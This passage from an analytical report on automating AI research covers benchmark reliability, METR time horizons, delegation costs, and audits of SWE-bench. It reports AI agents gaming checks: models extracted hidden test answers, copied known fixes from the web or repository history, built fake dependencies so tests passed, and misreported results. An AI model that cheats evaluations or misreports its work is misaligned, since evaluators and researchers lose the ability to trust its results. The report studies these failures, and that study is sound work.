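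Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught it each time. Owen and Bye saw very different behavior. The task may explain the difference, since an agent writing a paper has no single score to maximize, but the two studies also used different models.

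Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and other experts can check both in the published reviews and logs.

### ResearchFlow-Eval

In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored each stage of a research project separately, which makes it easier to see where a project goes wrong. They took a published method for decoding movement from brain recordings and divided the research into ten claims, each with a criterion the evidence had to meet. For example, the main claim required the decoder to beat every baseline on all three subjects. Nine agent systems had to review the literature, state their claims, design a method, plan and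 run the experiments, analyse the results and write a paper. They had one GPU and up to 72 hours, and each system did the project twice. Two language models graded the work against the original paper.

Out of 100 points, the systems averaged 60.9 for design and planning, 42.2 for running the experiments, and 45.7 for analysis and writing. Jiang and colleagues call the drop after planning an "execution gap". The gap depends on what goes into each figure, though, and the average for planning combines four very different scores:

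| Stage | Average of nine systems | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | 70.1 | 80.7 |
| Stating claims and success criteria | 51.7 | 66.2 |
| Method design | 70.1 | 88.3 |
| Experiment planning | 51.6 | 72.9 |
| Running experiments | 42.2 | 65.6 |
| Results analysis | 45.9 | 70.6 |
| Paper writing | 45.6 | 73.1 |

The systems were good at finding earlier work and proposing a method, but much weaker at defining what would count as success and planning the experiments. Those last two tasks are the closest to what Owen calls detailed planning.

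Poor plans also explain some of the trouble with execution. Jiang and colleagues reran three of the systems with the original paper's work from all the earlier stages, and their execution scores rose by 19 to 31 points. Most of the increase came from better evidence for the claims, and less from code that ran better.

Few claims held up in the full projects. Of the 90 claims the nine systems had to establish between them in the first round, one judge accepted 14 and the other accepted 5. GPT-6 Astra reported success on eight of its ten claims, and the first judge accepted four. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported success on eight, and the same judge accepted three. Further attempts seldom helped. Over six tries at the main claim, Sol improved its decoder's score on one subject from 0.49 to 0.54 but still didn't meet the criterion.

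The scores follow the original paper closely, so they may undervalue a good alternative approach, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-6 Astra was both a judge and one of the systems tested. Nearly all the detail comes from one project, though the systems had similarly modest results on a second, where they met 25 of 88 claims.

Better models help. In the same scaffold, the average score for running experiments rose from 40.5 with GPT-5.5 to 56.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.6 with GPT-6 Astra, and the score for results analysis rose from 43.8 to 70.6. Four systems that gave GPT-5.5 research skills or a prescribed workflow all scored below plain Codex with the same model.

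### Where agents have completed useful research

According to Kirgis and colleagues, however, agents have beaten expert humans at several kinds of machine-learning research. Their examples include Prime Intellect's record in the NanoGPT speedrun and a 2026 project by Wen and colleagues, in which agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This problem matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents outperformed a human comparison group whose effort had a fixed limit.

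Fable set a record in another speedrun, where the goal is to train a classifier on the CIFAR-10 images as fast as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Fable built on a solution from Hiverge, a name that also appears in the NanoGPT history. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on that solution. They started from an older one and gained mostly by shortening the training schedule. The post's measurements come from 200 runs of each solution, so a lucky result is much less likely than in the agents' own reports to Epoch AI. But Fable was also unusually good at exploiting gaps in the rules, as the post's title indicates.

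In all these cases, people chose the problem and the measure of success. The same is true of two systems that *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes in a comparison of autonomous research projects. POISE searches for new reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models, which is close to what InnovationEval requires, and DataMaster searches for better training data.

| Project | What people fixed | What the agents decided |
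|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT optimiser track | Model, data and target | The optimiser and a few related settings |
| Training a strong model under a weaker one | The problem and how to score it | The training method |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Data and target | Changes to the network, the schedule and the GPU code |
| POISE | The training interface, equal budgets and the experiments' settings | Parts of the learning algorithm |
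| DataMaster | The learning algorithm | Which data to find, combine and process |

People had therefore already done much of the detailed planning. With the budget and other settings fixed, every comparison in POISE has a fair baseline, and the agent can't change several unrelated things at once. Automatic scoring also handles most of the analysis. Choosing the best of many candidates on a single test can still favour lucky ones. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* notes that POISE's published procedure doesn't specify a further evaluation on untouched data after selection.

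None of this makes the discoveries less useful, because a person has to set up such a problem only once. Agents can then run thousands of experiments on it, as they did for Prime Intellect. But we can't tell from these cases whether an agent could have set up the problem itself.

A few systems have had more freedom. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a workshop at a leading conference in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Zochi, from the company Intology, had a paper accepted that year at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, though people helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to reviewers. These are real successes by the standard human researchers have to meet, but reviewers apply that standard inconsistently. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, each rejected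 about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the one that gets in.

The newest benchmark, Synthetic Sciences' FrontierML, has 25 research challenges. Agents have 12 hours and access to H100 GPUs to develop their own experiments and evaluation metrics. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported in November 2026 that all five models in the first test fell below the target.

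How much these failures will slow the automation of AI research depends on how much of the work is open-ended. Much of it consists of lowering a known error or cost, and agents are already productive at this once someone has specified the goal and the limits. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies comes from such well-specified problems and how much from open-ended questions like the two they tested.

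## How reliable must an agent be before its engineering can go unchecked?

When an agent reports that a method failed, the fault may lie with the method or, as one of Owen's participants pointed out, with the agent's code. A researcher who can estimate what fraction of similar ideas work, and how often the agent implements an idea correctly, can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each explanation is.

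Say that 30 of every 100 ideas work and that the agent's code is correct 80% of the time. The agent then gets 24 of the 30 good ideas right and reports that they work. It spoils the other 6 and reports failures. The 70 bad ideas fail however well the agent codes them. Of the 76 reported failures, 6 would have worked, or about 8%. That share is higher if the agent is less reliable or the ideas are better:

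| Ideas that work | Agent's code correct | Reported failures per 100 ideas | Good ideas among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 76 | 6 | 8% |
| 30% | 50% | 85 | 15 | 18% |
| 60% | 80% | 52 | 12 | 23% |

Although the chance of error is only 8%, those six ideas are a fifth of all the good ones. A failure report is also weaker evidence against an idea that was promising to begin with. If an idea is already known to work, as SDPO was when Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up, a failure must come from the implementation or the test.

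The calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to spoil a good idea as a bad one, that a correct implementation always shows that a good idea works, and that a faulty implementation never looks like a success. These assumptions don't hold exactly in real experiments. If a correct implementation misses a quarter of the good ideas because the test has too few runs, the 8% becomes about 15%. If bugs or luck make 5% of the bad ideas look good, 13% of the reported successes are false.

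If the agent's mistakes are random, a second failed attempt lowers the chance that the idea was good from 8% to less than 2%. But if the agent misunderstood the method and will misunderstand it again, the second failure adds no information and the chance stays at 8%. The researcher therefore needs to know how often the agent fails and whether it keeps failing on the same things.

### How errors build up over a long task

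Most experiments take many steps, and a small chance of error at each one adds up. One participant wanted to divide the sparse-attention task into about 15 steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete all 15 correctly only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). At 99% per step, it would succeed 86% of the time. To finish 95% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

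These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent and that a single error ruins the result. An agent that corrects its own errors does better. If the 95% agent corrects half of its errors, only 2.5% of steps leave a lasting error, and it completes 68% of the tasks. If it corrects four-fifths of them, it does as well as the 99% agent, so better error-checking can improve results as much as better coding.

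Agents can catch some kinds of errors more easily than others. When code crashes, the agent can see that something is wrong, and often where, so it can try again. But when compiled code ignores a setting, as it did with the attention window in the NanoGPT speedrun, the agent sees no sign of a problem. As agents get better at recovering from crashes, silent errors like this will probably make up more of the remaining failures.

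### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

One of Owen's participants called current models "quite brittle" and expected their performance to swing unpredictably. Two participants wanted evaluations to measure reliability, for instance by comparing an agent's best performance with its average performance.

Researchers use two measures for this, and they can give very different impressions of the same agent. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

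- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of solving a problem at least once in five tries (pass@5, or 1 − 0.2^5), but only a 33% chance of solving it in all five (pass^5, or 0.8^5).

On a set of tasks, the gap between the two measures also depends on where the failures occur. Each agent in this table succeeds in half of its attempts overall:

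| Pattern of success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the other half | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 97% | 3% |
| Always solves a third, never solves a third, solves the rest half the time | 66% | 34% |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5 that are close to the third pattern. In repeated runs on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher who learned which tasks fell into which group could delegate the ones GPT-5 reliably completes and stop trying it on the ones it always fails.

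MLE-bench's Kaggle competitions show the same clustering. On average, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight attempts would have won at least one medal in 77% of the competitions. The actual figure was 34.1%, so the extra attempts mostly failed where earlier ones had failed.

Newer models can do much longer tasks, though not dependably. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI forecasting whose author works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Each task would take a person more than eight hours. Someone who could recognise a good solution could have used the model's work on 74% of the tasks, but someone who had to trust the first answer could have relied on it for only 21%.

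Consistency can also improve quickly. METR (2026) compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the five research-engineering problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 failed at least some attempts on four of them, with success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, scored 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% on the same four. The problems are public, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

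METR typically makes only six to eight attempts at each task, so even a perfect record is weak evidence of high reliability. An agent with a true success rate of 69% will succeed in all eight of eight attempts about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate below 99% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row. A researcher would want much stronger evidence of reliability than these tests provide before leaving an agent's work unchecked.

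### When it makes sense to pick the best attempt

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can easily and reliably recognise success. For example, a researcher who wants a faster GPU program can run ten versions, discard those whose output differs from the original's, and time the rest. If nine of them fail, the researcher has lost only computing time.

If a check makes mistakes, the benefit of using it depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose a test accepts every correct solution but also accepts 10% of wrong ones. With an agent that is right 80% of the time, 98% of the accepted solutions are correct. With an agent that is right 20% of the time, the figure is 71%, and at 2% it is only 17%. Rerunning the agent until a solution passes makes it more likely that some solution will pass, but doesn't change these percentages. Repeated attempts are therefore most misleading on the hardest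 problems, where the agent is rarely right and people are most tempted to keep trying.

Agents may also look for ways around the check. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. If an agent can defeat a check, each extra attempt gives it another chance to find out how.

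Choosing the best result is even riskier when the score is noisy. Suppose a method scores 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between identical runs. If an agent runs it ten times without changing anything and keeps the highest score, that score will average about 71.5, since the best of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best run will look like an improvement of at least one point 82% of the time.

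An agent can do this without intending to deceive. It may make ten small changes that do nothing, keep the version with the highest score and describe that change as the cause. The near-identical reruns in InnovationEval had the same effect. The remedy is to rerun the chosen version with new random starting values and report only the new scores, which will fall back to around 70 if the change did nothing. The baseline should get the same treatment, since comparing the best of ten runs with a single ordinary run favours the method that had more tries.

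### METR's time horizon

These calculations need a realistic value for the agent's success rate, which depends heavily on the length of the task. METR's time horizon is the most widely cited attempt to measure this relationship. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours measure how hard the task is. The agent usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

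METR uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, from one-second exercises to problems that take more than 20 hours. It estimates each model's horizon as follows:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where nobody tried or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length.
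2. The agent attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, t. The formula is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Groups of similar tasks get less weight per task, so that a large group doesn't dominate.
4. To see how much the answer depends on the particular tasks, METR redraws the groups, tasks and attempts at random many times and fits the curve again.

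The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short posts on LessWrong, lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in March 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gave the 80% horizon of the best model at the time as 1 hour 10 minutes. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of about five for GPT-5 and about ten for the best model of early 2026.

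That drop is steeper than a constant error rate would produce. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error for each minute a task takes a human, as in the calculation with 15 equal steps, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The larger gap suggests that length explains only part of a task's difficulty, and that agents find some short tasks hard and some long ones easy. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others, which fits this explanation.

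METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the fitted curve wouldn't work either, because it fits poorly for short tasks. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours and 80% horizon of 70 minutes give a β of about 0.6, which puts its 95% horizon at about five minutes and its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. Opus 4.6 was probably more dependable than that. A researcher who needs 99% reliability can't establish it from the headline figure, and has to test the agent on the work in question.

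The poor fit affects the 50% figure too. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removes its good results on RE-Bench.

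The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Even so, METR considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty. Planned Obsolescence reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon.

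By June 2026, how METR counted cheating mattered more than any of this. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports METR's three estimates for the model. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures, METR's usual rule, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these measurements robust, and it had already warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

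On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR added longer tasks and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a week. The length of task that models can finish, known as their time horizon, was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On these figures, models reached a 40-hour horizon about half a year sooner than one of Field and colleagues' interviewees had expected. In January 2026, *Planned Obsolescence* forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but within weeks it abandoned that forecast as much too conservative.

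Other researchers' analyses support the trend in METR's time horizons more than the individual horizon figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

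METR (2026) had also found almost the same long-run doubling time, about 196 days, with its older and newer sets of tasks. But some doublings are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Recent progress has been on tasks of several hours, a range in which longer tasks are harder.

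### When delegation saves time

Because someone has to check an unreliable agent's work, delegation saves a person's time only if

time to instruct + time to check + (chance of failure × time to redo) < time to do the task.

If a failed task must be redone from scratch, the condition is simpler. The agent's success rate must exceed the time spent instructing and checking it divided by the time the researcher would take to do the task. Suppose a debugging task would take the researcher four hours. Describing it takes 15 minutes, and checking the repair takes 10 because the researcher only has to run the program again. The agent saves time on average if it succeeds more than 25/240 of the time, or about 10%.

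Now suppose the four-hour task is to work out why a new method did better than the old one. Describing the task still takes 15 minutes, but checking the answer might take three and a half hours, because the researcher has to go back through the runs, look for unfair comparisons and consider other explanations. The agent has to be right 94% of the time for the researcher to break even. The times are invented, but they show why Owen judged reliability less crucial for debugging and essential for analysis. An agent that is wrong half the time can be very useful for debugging, but using it for analysis can take longer than doing the work without it.

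The required reliability also depends on the size of the task. If a line of code would take five minutes to write, and asking for it and reading it take four, the assistant has to be right 80% of the time to break even. A much less reliable agent can still save time on a larger task with a quick test.

Debugging loses this advantage when the fault is hard to trigger. If a race condition between GPU queues spoils one run in ten, a repair that does nothing will pass a single test 90% of the time. The researcher needs 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. With large training runs, that many tests could cost more than the repair is worth.

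So far the researcher has checked everything. Leaving work unchecked saves the checking time, but errors then come to light later, when they cost more. If a check would catch every error, skipping it makes sense when

chance of failure × extra cost of finding the error late < cost of checking.

When a check takes two hours and an error found late wastes an extra 40, an agent can go unchecked if it fails less than 5% of the time. The limit falls to 0.5% if a thorough check takes eight hours and an error would spoil a large training run, wasting the equivalent of 1,600 hours. A hidden seed error spoiled a large run for SmolLM3's team, who lost about a trillion tokens' worth of training. A fault that stops the program at once wastes almost no extra time, so even a poor agent needs no separate check for it. The required reliability therefore depends on the job, and the same agent may be good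 enough for one part of an experiment but not for another.

A laboratory applying this rule would need to measure the failure rate on its own work. OpenAI's records of how often people step in are one possible source. Benchmarks may understate this rate, because their tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

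Automation will also change how much work checking takes and how well it is done. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that automated researchers could produce far more code and experiments for people to review, and that their errors could be harder to notice. People who no longer write the code may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But agents leave extensive logs, and other AI systems could do some of the reviewing. This would help most if the reviewer made different mistakes from the agent, since a copy of the same model may miss the same errors. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers spend their time and how often defects get past review. It is unclear how often AI-introduced errors get past review now, and laboratories can't work out which tasks are safe to leave unchecked until they know.

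## How closely do test cases resemble real research engineering?

An agent's failure rate on a benchmark is useful to a laboratory only if the benchmark's tasks resemble the laboratory's own. Three of the eight researchers Owen interviewed, at a time when people mostly used AI as an assistant, were particularly worried that tests of independent agents wouldn't reflect automation in practice. Participants also suggested many ways to make such tests more realistic.

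### What the researchers asked for

Four participants wanted many versions of each task, varying in difficulty and codebase size. A single task might happen to match something in a model's training data, and an agent that solved it could still fail at others. Other suggestions were to include system-wide changes and errors that produce wrong results without a clear message.

One participant wanted to grade the sparse-attention task step by step. Owen agrees that this would show progress in more detail, but expects such grading to be hard to design.

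Three participants would have started with work that takes many hours and looks easy to automate, such as "babysitting" training runs, reproducing intermittent errors, and adjusting a dataset and retraining to see what changes. Two wanted tasks that might delay everything else, such as using small experiments to predict how a large model will behave.

Three people also wanted the test cases to include bugs from real projects, but the published fixes may already be in a model's training data. This has been a serious problem for SWE-bench, which consists entirely of real fixes.

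### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report and grades its fix with the tests that came with the original fix. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark to judge how well its models could work independently, but found that some tasks were hard or impossible to solve as written. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a fix had to show a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

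OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three people rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3%. It selected 500 of the remaining tasks for a new set, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. The new set had more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original had understated models' abilities. OpenAI estimated that fewer than a tenth of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer over an hour. It also warned that some of the tasks were probably in models' training data, because the projects were public.

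Developers widely reported their scores on the new set. By February 2026 the best was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them:

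- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs over a detail. One set of tests could run only if the repair contained a function named get_annotation, a name that appeared nowhere in the task.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered things the task hadn't asked for. In one case the original repair had fixed three bugs, and the agent received a description of only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

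These faults affected 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task but none of these would score 83.6%. The best model scored 80.9%, which left almost no room for real improvement.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, could be solved only by adding a setting called edit_only, which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced this setting in version 4.1.

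To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their repairs. Gemini reproduced one repair with the correct line numbers when given only the task's ID. OpenAI concludes that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

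OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores that month and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in several programming languages, and the repairs often span several files. The Center for AI Safety also adopted it for its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. In OpenAI's contamination checks, no model could reproduce a complete repair from the new benchmark.

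OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, less than five months later. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had done another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

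Many of the test's faults were familiar. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specified one space, although only a repair with two would pass. Other tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs.

The two audits imply that some of the best model's success was suspect. If 27.4% of tasks were broken and the other 72.6% were sound, a score of 80.3% must include at least 7.7 points from broken tasks. Lenient tests were the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks, so they explain only part of this. By the engineers' figures, at least 14.4 points came from broken tasks, and 9.4% of tasks had lenient tests. The remaining four or five points in each case must come from tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading. The model might have guessed what those tests required, or already known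 or found the answer.

Agents were certainly finding answers. The test environment contained the project's full change history, including the repair and other later changes, and many set-ups also allowed web access. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit at the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved the known repair, usually from the web. When Cursor removed the history and restricted web access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

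These figures also suggest that Opus could have solved most of the tasks it looked up. It retrieved the repair on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but lost only 14 points without access. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in another frontier model in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. The model copied the published repair on 351 tasks, and 237 of its successes held up after they blocked the site that hosted the repairs. An agent that copies a repair may still be able to solve the task itself, but a score that includes copied answers doesn't measure that ability.

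Leaks also distort comparisons between models, because some models use them far more than others. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Jain's stricter test, and GPT models generally lost less than the newest Claude models. Opus 4.6 did sometimes copy, though. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the company Datacurve found that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had read the stored answer in over 12% of the runs it reviewed. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Opus 4.8 when the analysis firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its coding index in June.

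A repaired version of SWE-bench Pro came out in October 2026. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 tasks and repaired another 391, together two-thirds of the original set. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks that AI audits had flagged. When an engineer corrected a task's instructions, a colleague who had never seen the original tried to solve the task from the new text alone. The correction was accepted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

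Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain. The best models scored 23.3% when the benchmark was new, but much of its apparent difficulty came from faulty tests. One task required an agent to list a Mac's installed applications. Its instructions left out the requirement to remove the ".app" ending from the names, and no agent had ever solved it. Once the instructions included that requirement, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved the task.

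### Would a project accept the code?

Even a correct test checks only whether the program behaves as it should. A team that keeps using the code also cares whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

In *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff then examined 15 of its pull requests (proposed code changes), including four that had passed the tests. None of the 15 was ready to be merged into the project. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation.

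The reviewers estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue. A person who started from the agent's version might therefore still save up to two-thirds of the work, before subtracting the time needed to read it.

METR's second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used reviewers who maintain the projects. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 issues and five models. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them which were written by AI.

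The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so part of the rejection rate reflects differences between reviewers. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the automatic score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it after. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged.

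Maintainers rejected some repairs for style, but they also rejected some that broke other code or didn't fix the bug, even though these had passed every test. The gap stayed about the same when METR also counted repairs that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to acceptance.

The maintainers also reviewed repairs that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid repair for only one of those issues. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, which found serious faults in more than half of the tasks examined. One explanation is that a test that wrongly rejects some correct repairs can still correctly reject a bad one. METR's sample was also small and came from only three projects.

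The agents in both studies had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the code after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standard. The newest model in the second study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's agents may do considerably better. But the tasks were easy in one respect, since the original human fixes changed only about 17 lines of code on average.

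The gap probably matters less for prototypes than for the shared training code that a whole laboratory depends on. A researcher may throw away an experiment's code within a week and not care whether it follows a style guide. But a change to shared code that passes its tests and breaks something else unnoticed can spoil other people's experiments.

### Vague requests, fixed scores, small runs and absent colleagues

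Benchmark tasks usually come with long, careful instructions, but people at work tend to write short, informal requests. *RealSWE* (2026) compares the two by giving agents SWE-bench-style problems both in their original wording and as realistic requests. Success rates fell by 6.4 percentage points on average with the realistic wording. The gap between strong and weak models also shrank, so part of a strong model's lead on benchmarks may depend on having full instructions.

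An agent given vague instructions may also act on the wrong thing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests this with 69 groups of tasks based on real incidents in running software systems. When the instructions left the target unclear, agents often acted on the wrong one, and signs that a mistake would do wide damage had little effect on them. In research, an agent told to clear out old checkpoints could similarly delete the only copy of a model someone still needed.

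Some newer benchmarks include working out what a person wants as part of the task. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) has reference answers for the intermediate stages as well as tests for the final code, much as Owen's participant had suggested. Such tests take a lot of work to make. In this case, quality checks reduced more than 2,000 candidate tasks to 163.

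Test cases also differ from real research in having a fixed score. A researcher wants a method that works, and the score is only one sign of that. An agent in a test or in training has a number to raise and may find a way to raise it without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model in training at the AI company Poolside that gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro in one weekend and reached about 64%. It had learned to find the fix in the project's history. When Poolside removed the history, its staff found further reward hacking. The company's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the official versions of all four agentic benchmarks it used had loopholes of this kind.

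The problem also persisted without web access. Dan and colleagues found that when agents couldn't download software their repair needed, some built a fake version of it. These repairs passed the tests on the agent's own copy of the system but failed on a clean one. A researcher who tried to use such a repair on another machine would have noticed the failure immediately.

Most benchmarks also use small experiments, and some faults appear only in large ones. For example, an agent tested on a short run might never encounter the dataloader fault that slowed SmolLM3's training. Owen's participants suggested no remedy, and a full-size test would cost about as much as the training run it imitates.

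Finally, the agent in a benchmark has no colleagues, and nobody will maintain its code. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, studied agents' pull requests on GitHub and found that acceptance depended on more than code quality. Agents did well when they responded to reviewers' comments and moved towards what the reviewers expected. In open-source projects, agents' code has also been rewritten or removed more than people's.

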